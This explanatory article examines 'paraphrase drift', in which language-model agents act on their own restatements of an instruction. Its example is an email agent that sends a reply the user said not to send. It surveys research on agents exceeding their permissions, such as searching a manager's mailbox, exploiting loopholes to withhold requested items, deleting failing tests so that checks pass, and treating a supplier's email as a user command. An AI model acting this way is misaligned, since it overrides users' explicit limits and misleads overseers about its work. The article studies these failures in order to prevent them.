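# Paraphrase drift in language-model agents: acting on a restatement instead of the instruction itself

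## How an agent comes to work from its own wording

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task step by step, using tools such as an email account or a file system. People give it instructions in ordinary words, but it rarely works from those words alone. It also writes its own versions of them in its reasoning, in summaries of long conversations, in briefs for other agents and in notes for later. Each of these versions is a restatement, and the user's exact words are the source text. Most restatements do no harm. Paraphrase drift is the failure in which an agent acts on a restatement that differs from the source text in what it asks for, permits or forbids. The term is not yet established in research, and most work on the failure appears under other names.

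A language model on its own only produces text. It reads a sequence of tokens, each about the size of a word or a piece of a word, and generates more tokens. It keeps no record of the conversation between calls, so the surrounding software has to send it everything it needs each time. That input can include the agent's own earlier text, so the agent's wording can matter as much as the user's.

### The agent loop

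Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The loop begins when the software assembles a prompt, meaning all the text the model will read on that call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explains that the model then either writes a final answer or requests a tool call. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model only emits a structured request, and ordinary software searches the mailbox, edits the file or sends the email. The software adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the model writes a message that requests no tool.

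Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a user asking an agent to fix the failing tests in a file. The agent runs the tests and finds three failures, opens the two relevant files, edits one of them, and runs the tests again before it writes to the user. The user's one sentence leads to four rounds of model output.

The user's sentence is also a small part of what the model reads. It comes after the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from whoever built the product, which the user normally doesn't see. In the worked example in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the system prompt of the coding agent Claude Code takes up 4,200 tokens. The model also reads descriptions of the available tools and, in Codex, messages about which folders the agent may change and which machine it is running on. Each message has a role that marks its source. Bolin lists the roles in decreasing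 order of priority as system, developer, user and assistant, where "assistant" means the model's own output.

All of this has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* puts the limit at one million tokens for current Claude models and 200,000 for some older ones, including the model's own output. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill the window, and quality slips well before it is full. The model compares every token with every other, so a prompt of *n* tokens contains *n*² pairs, and Anthropic's engineers report that models recall details less accurately as the number of tokens rises.

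Many models also write a chain of thought, reasoning text that comes before an answer or an action. Users may see only a condensed form of it or nothing at all, but the model reads it again. In Bolin's example, the user's message is "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md". The model reasons about the task and asks to open the file. The next prompt contains the whole previous prompt, followed by the model's reasoning, its request and the contents of the file. The visible summary of that reasoning begins with the heading "Adding an architecture diagram for README.md", which is a good restatement of the user's request.

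How long an agent's reasoning stays in the prompt depends on the model. Anthropic's newer models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default. Its older models drop it when the user sends a new message, but keep it during a series of tool calls. After a dozen steps, the prompt may therefore contain the user's request once and the model's restatements of it many times, and the model chooses its next action based on all of this text.

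### A reply to Priya

Suppose a user tells an email agent, "Draft a reply to Priya, but don't send it." Priya has written to ask whether Tuesday's meeting can move to Thursday. The agent has tools to search the mailbox, open a message, save a draft and send an email.

On the first call, the model reads the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's nine-word instruction. It writes "Reply to Priya. Find her latest email first" in its chain of thought and requests a search. The software runs the search and adds the results to the prompt. On the second call, the model reads the whole prompt, including its own note, and asks to open the newest message. On the third call, the prompt also contains Priya's question. The model's note gives the task as "Reply to Priya", and the model has already found and read her email, so it concludes that only the answer remains. It writes two polite sentences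 about Thursday and requests the send tool. The request is well formed, so the software sends the email. On the fourth call, the model reads that the tool succeeded and tells the user that it has replied to Priya.

Every step after the note was sensible given its wording, so the error lies in the note itself. In ordinary English, replying to an email includes sending the reply, so "Reply to Priya" not only leaves out a condition but is an instruction to do the one thing the user ruled out. Keeping just the word "draft" would have pointed the agent to a different tool. The mistake is also hard to undo. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, uses sending an email as an example of a tool call with effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse.

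Under the rules in that document, the user's words should have taken priority. The document ranks messages by authority and puts the model's own earlier messages at the bottom, under the label "No Authority". It also instructs the model not to let those messages influence how it interprets higher-ranking principles. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for the August 2026 revision list no change to this ranking. But the rules describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match them. Better obedience would not remove the problem entirely, because a ranking settles a conflict only once the model has noticed one, and "Reply to Priya" looks like a short form of the user's instruction rather than a challenge to it.

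### Where restatements arise

The note about Priya came from the agent's reasoning. Agents also write down their understanding of the task in three other places.

Agents most often come to work from their own wording through their reasoning. An agent restates the task in its chain of thought before nearly every action, and often in a plan or to-do list as well. Codex has a built-in tool for keeping one.

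Compaction means replacing a long conversation with a shorter version, usually a summary, so that the agent can keep working. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software typically triggers it when the conversation has filled 90 to 95 per cent of the context window. The same model that does the work usually writes the summary. The default prompt in Anthropic's *Compaction* asks the model for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", but does not mention the user's conditions, so a summary could satisfy it with only "Found Priya's email about Thursday. Next step: reply."

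In a handoff, one agent gives another a task through a written brief. In Claude Code the second agent, or subagent, normally starts with a fresh context window, and Anthropic tells developers that the brief is the only content the first agent passes to it. The wording can change again when the subagent reports back, because the first agent may summarise the report before the user reads it.

An agent's memory consists of notes that it saves outside the context window and reads in a later session. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model automatically receives an instruction to assume that its context window "might be reset at any moment", which gives it good reason to save notes. Only some stored notes are restatements. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* distinguishes files of instructions that the user writes from notes that Claude writes itself, based on the user's corrections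 and preferences. Claude's notes might record the instruction "don't send Priya anything until I've seen it" as "likes to review important emails".

Reasoning differs from the rest because the source text is still in the prompt. The agent that emailed Priya could have reread the user's nine words before it called the send tool. After compaction, in a handoff or in a later session, the restatement has usually replaced the source text, so the agent has nothing to check it against. If the brief reads "Reply to Priya's email about Thursday", a subagent that sends the reply has followed its instructions exactly. OpenAI's ranking of messages can't help here either, because no user message remains to take priority over the agent's wording.

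In these cases the agent rarely loses the task itself. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can recover its progress by rereading the files it has produced, whereas a rule that exists only in the conversation is lost if the summary leaves it out. Anthropic warns developers that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive compaction. In the Priya case, a half-written draft would still be in the mailbox after a compaction, and the agent could finish it. But if the summary had left out "don't send it", the agent would have no record of that instruction.

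The two situations are not perfectly distinct. Developers can set up compaction to keep the most recent turns word for word and summarize only the older ones, as Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes. This protects what the user said last, but the opening request, which often contains the conditions, is the oldest message and so falls in the summarized part. Claude Code can also start a subagent as a "fork", which copies the whole conversation so far, so the subagent sees the user's own words. Codex's early compaction produced a plain-text summary, but Bolin reports that it now produces an encrypted item, which a user cannot read to check whether an instruction is still there.

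### Why agents restate instructions at all

Agents could not do much long work without rewording what people tell them. A task that runs for hours produces more text than the context window holds, so something has to be shortened or dropped. Anthropic's engineers think larger windows would only postpone the problem, because irrelevant material gets in the way at any size. Delegation relies on shortening too. The engineers say a subagent may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000, which leaves the first agent room to think about the result.

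Planning also requires new words, because users ask for an outcome and seldom spell out the particular steps that tool calls need. Nobody told the email agent to search the mailbox or to choose the newest of Priya's messages. It had to put those steps into words itself, and the user would have been annoyed if it had asked about each one. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that agents are expected to fill in details that instructions leave open, while carefully controlling side effects in the real world.

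Sometimes the agent's version is clearer than the user's. "Draft a reply to Priya, but don't send it" doesn't specify which of her emails the user means or where the draft should go. The agent might restate it as "Save an unsent draft in the mailbox that answers Priya's question about moving the meeting to Thursday." This shares few words with the original and adds details the user never mentioned, but an agent that acted on it would do what the user wanted. A user who saw it first could also correct it if the agent had picked the wrong email.

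## What paraphrase drift is and how to recognise it

Shared wording is a poor guide to whether an agent can safely act on a restatement. The restatement "Reply to Priya" used only the user's own words and still led to the wrong action, so the definition depends on what each text instructs the agent to do.

An agent shows paraphrase drift when all of these hold:

1. Somebody has given the agent an instruction in exact words, the source text.
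2. The agent has made its own version of those words.
3. The version differs from the source text in what it asks for, permits or forbids.
4. The agent's action follows the version.

An agent that reorganises a mailbox nobody mentioned is making a mistake, but it isn't paraphrase drift, because there was no instruction about the mailbox to depart from. If the user writes "Thursday" but means Tuesday, an agent that proposes Thursday has followed its instruction, so that isn't drift either. A wrong note counts as drift only if the agent acts on it. If the email agent had written "Reply to Priya" but then reread the user's message and saved a draft, it would have done the right thing despite the note.

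An agent's mistake can be paraphrase drift even when it does no harm. If the agent sends an email based on an instruction the user never gave, that is still drift even if she turns out to be glad the email was sent, and the same mistake may matter more next time.

### Putting the exact words back

Finding a wrong note alongside a wrong action does not show that one caused the other. An email agent that was told to save drafts, but whose notes say to send replies, might send them out of a habit from training, whatever its notes contain. To test this, one can take the prompt as it stood before the action, replace the restatement with the source text, and let the model choose again. The restatement made the difference if the model now saves a draft, but not if it still sends the email.

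One rerun is weak evidence, because a model can choose differently each time it is given the same prompt. Suppose the agent sends the email in 18 of 20 runs when its prompt contains "Reply to Priya", and in 1 of 20 when it contains the user's own sentence instead. The difference of 85 percentage points is an estimate of how much the restatement contributed.

The rerun also has to start early enough. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, point out that an instruction can go out of date and leave behind plans and conclusions that the agent drew from it. The same happens with a bad restatement. By the third call in the Priya example, the agent had already concluded that only the answer remained. Replacing the note but keeping that conclusion would leave part of the error in the prompt, and could make the note look harmless when it wasn't. It is safer to rerun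 from the step where the restatement first appears, with everything that followed from it removed.

### Kinds of change

Restatements go wrong in fairly few ways. The examples below are invented, but apart from Priya's email they could come from any office.

| Change | The user's words | The agent's version | What the agent then does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dropping a condition | "Draft a reply to Priya, but don't send it" | "Reply to Priya" | Sends the reply |
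| Weakening a condition | "Ask me before you book anything" | "Check with the user where possible" | Books a hotel when the user is slow to answer |
| Strengthening a preference | "I'd rather not fly in the morning" | "Never book morning flights" | Rejects the only flight that arrives in time |
| Widening the scope | "Delete the duplicate photos from June" | "Delete duplicate photos" | Deletes photos from every month |
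| Narrowing the scope | "List the dates in the contract and its annexes" | "List the dates in the contract" | Misses a deadline in an annex |
| Adding a detail | "Invite the team to lunch" | "Invite the team to lunch on Friday" | Invites everyone for a day the user never chose |
| Changing who said it | "Summarise this email" (a supplier's, which ends "please pay by Friday") | "User wants the invoice paid by Friday" | Pays the invoice |
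| Turning a question into an order | "Could we cancel the Berlin trip without a fee?" | "Cancel the Berlin trip" | Cancels it |

A short restatement can combine several of these changes. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent whose memory turns "do not delete outside auth" into "clean up irrelevant files". The original forbids deletion outside auth, the module that handles logins, and doesn't ask for any deletion. The restatement orders deletion across the whole project. It also leaves the agent to decide which files are "irrelevant", whereas anyone can check whether a file is in auth. In a longer example from the same paper, the tests for the login code are in a folder outside the module. An agent working from the restatement could delete a failing test as clutter and then truthfully report that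 no tests fail.

Li and colleagues use this hypothetical example to explain what they call constraint drift, in which a safety rule loses its force at some point in an agent's work. They say a rule has force if it is available when the agent acts, is attached to the authority the agent is acting under, can be checked against what the action does, and can be reconstructed afterwards. Constraint drift includes some failures that involve no rewording, such as an access key leaking in a message between agents, or a deletion that nobody can later show was authorised. But it covers only rules that matter for safety, whereas paraphrase drift can also lead to a lunch invitation for the wrong day.

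A change of speaker needs care because a restatement can get the request right but misstate who made it. For example, an email that a user shares may ask for an invoice to be paid by Friday, and a model may restate this as the user's request. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, treats instructions in a shared email as information, not as commands. Attributing the request to the user removes the information the model needs to apply that rule. The loss is worse in a stored memory, because the model may no longer have the email to check.

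### Comparing what the two texts permit

The difference between a source text and a restatement becomes easier to see when one lists the actions that each permits. Let *S* be the set of actions that the source text permits and *R* the set that the restatement permits. For the Priya email, considering only the two actions that matter:

- *S* = {draft}
- *R* = {draft, send}

The over-permission is the set of actions in *R* but not in *S*, here {send}. The over-restriction is the set of actions in *S* but not in *R*, which is empty here. The agent used its extra permission, so this is drift.

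A restatement can also permit less than the instruction does. If the user writes "Tell Priya that Thursday is fine" and the agent notes "Prepare a message for Priya for the user to send", then *S* is {draft, send} and *R* is {draft}. Priya gets no answer, and the user may not find out until the meeting. Over-restriction is harder to notice than over-permission, because an agent that holds back looks careful. Both errors can occur together. If an agent told to move Priya's meeting and leave Tom's alone mixes up the names, its restatement permits the move the user ruled out and not the one she wanted.

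The comparison also needs a second pair of sets, for the actions that each text requires. An agent that drops the annexes from its restatement is still permitted to read them, but it no longer has a reason to. Prohibitions don't need their own sets, because a text forbids whatever it does not permit. A restatement is faithful if both the permitted sets and the required sets match.

The actions also need enough detail. "Send" is one action in the Priya example, but the instruction "show me the draft first" would split it into two: sending before the user has approved the draft, which she forbids, and sending afterwards, which she allows. Naming the tool may not be enough either. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's permissions by the data it may read, the tools it may use, the scope of the task and how long it may carry on. In the paper's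 example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but it also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The draft is exactly what the user asked for, so a list containing only "draft" and "send" would not reveal the problem.

A reviewer can recognise drift after the fact by checking whether the source text and the restatement each permitted the action the agent took. If only one of them did, that is a sign of drift. Checking a restatement in advance is harder, because nobody can list every command a coding agent might run, and the one that exposes the difference may not have come up yet.

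### Scoring the distance between two texts

A computer could check restatements at scale if the difference came out as a number. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a score of this kind for an agent's memory. It uses embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, often hundreds of them, and gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Each list works like an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Cosine similarity, the usual way to compare two such arrows, depends on the angle between them and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The drift score is

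drift = 1 − sim(E(*M*), E(*K*))

where *M* is the memory in its present form, *K* is a true record of what it should contain, E is the embedding model and sim is cosine similarity. In practice, an unaltered log of the original conversation can stand in for *K*. With only two numbers per text, a memory at (3, 4) and a record at (4, 3) have a similarity of (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, and so a drift of 0.04.

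Lam and colleagues illustrate the problem with a user who tells an agent, "I like mild spicy food". After one summary, the memory holds "likes spicy food", and later "loves very spicy food", until the agent suggests wings made with ghost peppers. The first rewrite drops "mild" and the next strengthens what is left, though neither change looks serious on its own. In their mathematical analysis, if each rewrite adds at most a small error, the expected drift after *T* rewrites is at most *T* times that error.

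A lost "don't" does not fit this picture, because a single rewrite can reverse the instruction, and the score probably wouldn't catch it. "Draft a reply to Priya, but don't send it" and "Draft a reply to Priya, then send it" share seven words and concern the same person and email, so their embeddings may well be close together. "Save an unsent draft in the mailbox that answers Priya's question about moving the meeting to Thursday" is faithful to the first instruction, but it could easily score as the larger drift because it adds a mailbox, a meeting and a day of the week. Embedding models do register negation to some degree, which probably varies by model. The paper is conceptual and contains no experiments, so it gives no evidence on whether the score would catch the reversal.

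Some weaknesses come from the formula itself, whichever model one uses. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so the score doesn't show whether an agent has gained or lost permission to send. The score also covers the whole memory, and three missing words will usually move the embedding of a long memory less than that of a single sentence. Those three words could be a condition, which is the sort of thing that goes missing. The score seems better suited to flagging memories that differ greatly from the record, so that a person can review them, than to confirming that a particular instruction was preserved.

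Lam and colleagues also propose a logical check that would reject a new memory if it contradicts a protected set of core facts. This could catch "The user wants the reply sent" if the original instruction is among those facts. It would miss "The user wants a draft for Priya", which leaves out the ban on sending but doesn't contradict any of the core facts.

### What the user plainly meant

Comparing permissions requires deciding what the source text permits, and instructions rarely settle this word by word. Anthropic, for example, has published guidance that Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so a single word would be too literal a reply. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation,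 avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI likewise expects its models to follow both the letter and the spirit of higher-authority instructions when instructions conflict. OpenAI's notes on the August 2026 revision list no change to this either.

A faithful restatement keeps what the author plainly meant, which may be more or less than the literal words. In Anthropic's examples, a user who asks for a bug fix probably wants the code to stay in the same programming language, even if she never says so. Restating her request as "Rewrite this part so that the bug goes away" is unfaithful because it would permit a change of language. She probably also wants the program as a whole to work, but Anthropic says that Claude should point out other bugs and not necessarily fix them.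 "Get the program working" therefore reads too much into the request, replacing it with her reason for asking.

Anthropic imagines an airline that tells its customer service assistant not to discuss the current weather, even if a customer asks. A new employee would guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting flight delays, and would tell customers that they can't discuss the weather. Suppose the agent restates the rule as "Don't predict flight delays". That may be an accurate guess at the purpose, but it permits discussing the current weather, which the airline ruled out. An agent can use a rule's purpose to work out what an unclear word covers, but it should not use the purpose to replace a clear rule.

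A practical test is whether the person who gave the instruction would have accepted the restatement as her own if she had seen it before the agent acted. The test gives no answer when she hadn't thought about the question, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree about the result. It is still better than counting changed words, because even a word-for-word copy can fail it, for example when "do the same for the others" reaches an agent that never learned who the others are.

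### Hard cases

Suppose a user writes "Send the agenda to Pryia", and the address book contains a Priya but nobody called Pryia. If the agent restates this as "Send the agenda to Priya", it changes the name but is faithful, because the user plainly meant Priya. If the user writes "Mari" and the address book contains both Maria and Marie, either correction adds a detail the user didn't supply, so the agent should ask. Because faithfulness here depends on the address book, the same restatement can be faithful for one user and unfaithful for another.

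"Can you open the file?" is grammatically a question, but people use it as a request. "Yes" would be a useless answer, and an agent that notes "Open the file" has understood the user. The Berlin question in the table has the same form, but that user wants information to help her decide, so "Yes, until Friday" is a good answer. Since grammar doesn't separate the two, the agent has to consider which reply would satisfy the person asking. If that remains unclear, the agent can decide by how much harm a mistake would do. Opening a file does little damage if the user only wanted to know whether it was possible. Cancelling a trip may do a lot, and answering the question first only requires the user to send one more message.

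Instructions also change. Suppose a user says "don't send it" and ten minutes later says "Fine, send it". The agent's earlier note, "Draft only, do not send", is no longer faithful. The source text is best understood as everything the user has said about the task up to the moment of action, with later messages overriding earlier ones. If the agent relies on its old note and holds the email back, that is paraphrase drift with over-restriction. If the second message arrives after the agent has acted, there was no failure, because the note still matched the user's wishes when the agent acted.

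Loopholes raise a different problem, because a model can understand a request and still depart from it. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects as they could, such as gold rings, and also to comply with the user's requests. The user then asked for "some" of the objects. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (2024) handed over only one in 318 of 480 trials. When asked separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one, it answered correctly every time, so it had understood the request but acted on the reading that suited its other goal.

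Such a model might still write "The user asked for one ring" in its reasoning, which would look exactly like paraphrase drift in the transcript. Restoring the user's exact word, "some", helps tell the two apart. A model that had misread the request should then hand over more rings, while a model that was looking for an excuse should find another. Clearer notes can help with drift, but not with a model that already knows what the user meant. Under OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec*, a model should obey users and developers except in specific categories of request that call for a refusal or a safer answer. A model that understands a request and openly declines it for that reason has not drifted, though it may be wrong to decline.

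### Similar failures under other names

**Goal drift** is a change in what the agent pursues. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) defines it as a tendency to deviate over time from the instructed goal. The usual experiment gives an agent a simulated fund to manage for maximum profit, then sends it news and messages that push it towards cutting emissions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that most models from 2025 held to the goal under this pressure for 30 steps. Many of them slipped when they took over from a weaker model that had already drifted, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. This differs from paraphrase drift because some models stated the right goal but still failed to act on it. In one version, they put new money into the correct stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held.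 Drift is measured as the share of money in the wrong stocks, so an agent can score badly without misstating its instructions.

Paraphrase drift can be hard to identify when the instructions are vague. Menon and colleagues noticed that agents often wrote messages in line with the goal while part of the fund stayed in the wrong stocks. They then stated in the system prompt that the whole budget counted, including stocks the agent already held. GPT-5-mini, which had struggled before, then followed the goal consistently, while most other models improved only slightly or not at all. For GPT-5-mini at least, some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions.

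Zhang and colleagues use the term **intent drift** for cases where parts of a request that the user has replaced or withdrawn still affect the result. They took tasks with checkable answers and turned them into conversations in which a simulated user changes her mind. Eight models completely solved between 58 and 64 per cent of the tasks when they received the final request in one message, and between 18 and 26 per cent after the conversations with the most changes. Conversation length explains little of this drop, since the average score was 0.73 in a control conversation with the same number of turns and no changes, against 0.78 for the single message and 0.47 with the changes. An agent can show intent drift while working directly from the user's own outdated words. If it works from an outdated note instead, it shows both intent drift and paraphrase drift. Zhang and colleagues propose a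 fix called STATEFORGE, which keeps an explicit list of the requirements that still stand.

Cao and colleagues use **authorization drift** for cases where an agent exceeds its permissions while pursuing the user's goal, without an attacker or anyone else telling it to. They built 648 tasks that each offer a tempting shortcut the agent has no permission to take. Among 13 models, those that completed at least 90 per cent of the tasks exceeded their permissions in 43 to 61 per cent of runs. On 86 per cent of the tasks they analysed, at least one run finished the job within its permissions, so the violations were usually avoidable. The rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because every task was designed to contain a temptation. The agent that searched the manager's mailbox could have quoted its instruction exactly and still searched it. If it had first noted "Gather everything we have on this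 client" and searched because of that note, that would also have been paraphrase drift.

**Sensitivity to wording** is how much a model's behaviour changes when a person phrases the same request differently. In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury asked eight small open models to sort 4,000 news items into categories and return the answers in a strict format. They used one base prompt and three rewordings with identical requirements. Most models kept choosing the same categories, but answers often broke the required format. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met all the requirements in 50 per cent of its answers to the base prompt but in under 1 per cent of its answers to one of the rewordings. These rewordings kept the meaning of the instruction, whereas in paraphrase drift the agent's restatement changes the meaning, and its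 behaviour changes as a result.

This complicates the test of putting the exact words back. If an agent stops sending emails once the user's sentence replaces "Reply to Priya", the reason might be the restored condition, or the model might just respond better to that phrasing. A third set of runs can separate the two by replacing "Reply to Priya" with a faithful rewording, such as "Write Priya an answer and leave it unsent". If the agent saves a draft in those runs too, the change in meaning probably caused it to send the email. If it goes back to sending, the model is reacting to the phrasing, and a more accurate restatement might not have prevented the email.

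## Misreading an instruction that is still in view

The email agent had the user's nine words about Priya in its prompt on every call and still acted on its own note. A mechanism called attention sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. The user's sentence influences the output, but so do the model's later sentences about the task and the patterns it learned in training, which can be strong when a request looks like thousands of others.

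### Familiar problems with one condition changed

A model that relies on learned patterns should fail on a well-known problem when one condition is changed. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a test of 164 such problems. Eighty are variations on ten classic puzzles. In one variation, the task is to measure three gallons of water with a set of jugs that includes a three-gallon jug. The other 84 come from competition maths, with 34 from the AIME (an American contest for strong school students) and 50 from the hardest level of the MATH500 collection. GPT-4o-mini wrote five variants of each of 220 original problems, o4-mini filtered out the unusable ones, and a person checked the rest.

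The rabbit puzzle shows the failure most clearly. In the classic version, a newborn pair of rabbits takes a month to mature and then produces another pair every month, and the solver has to work out how many pairs there will be. The altered version describes the pair as "permanently infertile". A reasoning model, meaning one that writes a long chain of thought before it answers, went wrong like this:

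1. The stated condition settles the answer. The rabbits never breed, so there is one pair in every month.
2. The model considers this literal reading but dismisses it as "trivial".
3. It then reads the condition as "temporarily infertile", which brings back the classic rule that young rabbits can't breed yet.
4. From there it follows the classic solution, in which each month's total is the sum of the previous two: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, reaching 144 pairs in the twelfth month.

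Step 4 is sound given step 3, just as sending the email was sensible given the note "Reply to Priya". The only error is one changed word, and the correct word was in the prompt throughout. A model without the long chain of thought answered correctly.

Jang and colleagues use the term reasoning rigidity for cases where a model understands a condition but overrides it in favour of a familiar solution. They describe three patterns in the reasoning. In **interpretation overload**, the model drifts between several readings of a plain condition, as with the rabbits. In **input distrust**, it assumes that the user made a typing or translation error. One puzzle stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic about moving discs between pegs), but the model took that sentence for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway. In **partial instruction attention**, it uses only part of the instruction,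 usually the later or more striking part. An agent that kept "reply to Priya" and lost "don't send it" would fit this last pattern, although it lost the later part.

The researchers compared models with and without long reasoning, sampling 16 answers to each question. They counted a model as having understood the conditions if GPT-4o-mini judged that the first 15 paragraphs of its response contained any step resembling the correct solution. The table gives the results for the puzzles, in per cent, with the model without long reasoning first in each pair.

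| Models compared | Correct answers | Correct answers among responses that showed understanding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off / on | 68 / 37 | 74 / 38 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off / on | 65 / 38 | 74 / 38 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off / on | 73 / 53 | 80 / 66 |
| ChatGPT-4o / o4-mini | 59 / 30 | 64 / 56 |
| DeepSeek V3 / DeepSeek R1 | 54 / 51 | 66 / 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off / on | 66 / 66 | 70 / 69 |
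| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 30 / 38 | 41 / 39 |

With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B showed understanding in 96 per cent of its puzzle responses, against 84 per cent with reasoning off, yet it answered far fewer correctly. So most of its errors came after it had read the conditions correctly. The judge's test was lenient, though, because a model could pass by mentioning the right reading and then rejecting it. The effect also varied a lot between models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly showed it.

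On the maths problems the gap was similar for the Qwen3 models. Qwen3-235B's score on the altered AIME problems fell from 43 to 21 per cent when reasoning was on. These scores are less reliable than the puzzle scores, because at least two of the six sample maths problems in the paper have a wrong answer key. One key gives 1/36 as the smallest value of a fraction that can be as small as 1/84. Another lists 3 and −1 as the solutions to (*x*² + 2*x* + 1) / (*x*² − 1) = 2, but −1 makes the denominator zero. A model that checked its work and answered only 3 would be marked wrong, so such errors could make careful reasoning look worse than it is.

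Reducing reasoning has mixed effects. Forcing Qwen3-32B to answer after 2,000 tokens raised its score on the altered AIME problems from 30 to 51 per cent but cut its score on the originals from 73 to 29. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 39 per cent on the altered MATH500 problems with high reasoning effort and 27 per cent with low. The researchers also tried three hints telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typos and that it had to follow the instructions as given. The best one raised its score on the altered AIME problems to 43 per cent, still far below its score on the originals, so treating the alterations as typos explains only part of the failure.

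A model can start on the familiar solution and still recover. Jang and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy held up until about 40 per cent of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, and dropped sharply above that. In responses that ended with a wrong answer, the share of such paragraphs grew as the reasoning went on. Each paragraph based on the familiar version may have given the model more text supporting that version, though the measurement doesn't prove this.

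Newer models still misread questions that resemble a familiar type. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested people and language models on questions that look like riddles, some of which have plain answers. It concluded that current models treat any question in the form of a riddle as a trick question, even when it isn't one. People showed the opposite bias and reached similar overall accuracy, so average scores would not reveal the problem. The paper links the models' behaviour to how often a task pattern appeared in training.

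Jang and colleagues tested only maths and puzzles and say it is unclear whether the same rigidity arises elsewhere. With email, a model could fall back on the usual course of action instead of an official solution. Most people who ask for a reply want it sent, so "draft it but don't send it" is a common request with an unusual condition, much like the altered puzzles. This is an argument by analogy, but the experiment would be easy to repeat with email.

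### Misreadings in ordinary questions

The altered problems are meant to trip models up, so they can't show how often misreading happens in everyday use. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) offer a rough estimate from standard tests in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*. They had GPT-4o label the reasoning in 15,282 responses from 15 models. One label for the text-only models was "context misread", which GPT-4o applied to 2,727 of their 8,282 responses, or about a third. Responses with the label were correct 10 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for those without it.

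Models trained for long reasoning did not generally misread more often than the comparison models. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, the misreading rate was 33 per cent for the reasoning models and 40 per cent for the others. The rates were 20 and 23 per cent on MATH-500, and 42 and 41 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Reasoning can therefore make a model more rigid on altered problems without making it misread more often in general.

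The one-third figure is probably too high for current frontier models, since these text models had only 4 to 9 billion parameters and got about half of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong. GPT-4o also had the correct answer when it judged each response, which may have made it more likely to find a misreading in a wrong response. That would also exaggerate the gap in accuracy.

### Rules about the form of an answer

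A user's instructions often concern the form of the result more than the reasoning behind it. IFEval tests whether models follow such instructions, using 541 prompts with rules a program can check, such as "no commas" or "at least 300 words". In *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 13 of 14 models followed these rules less often when asked to reason step by step before answering. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score fell from 75 to 59 per cent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's barely changed.

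Asking for step-by-step reasoning also changes the prompt, which could itself affect the answer. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, avoided this by using models with a built-in switch for reasoning, so that the model and the user's words stayed the same. With reasoning on, five Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, satisfied all the rules in a prompt 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points less often. But 10 to 20 per cent of prompts changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass, so the small net drop is the result of many gains and losses that nearly cancel out.

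Reasoning helped with rules that need counting or coordination across the whole answer, such as a minimum number of words or a limit on how often a letter appears. Senthil Kumar calls these planning rules, and the Qwen3 models' compliance with them rose by 5.3 points with reasoning on. Compliance fell by 8.5 points on precision rules, which a single stray character can break, such as writing everything in lower case or ending with an exact phrase. He grouped the rules after seeing the Qwen3 results, which makes the split look neater than it might otherwise. But he then applied the same groups unchanged to four Hunyuan models from Tencent, and all four gained on planning rules and lost on precision rules.

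Longer answers account for much of the loss, because they are more likely to contain, for example, a forbidden comma. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers of similar length, the drop on precision rules shrank to about 2 points. Li, Yu and colleagues read the responses and found that reasoning often led models to add something meant to help that broke a rule, such as an English explanation in an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

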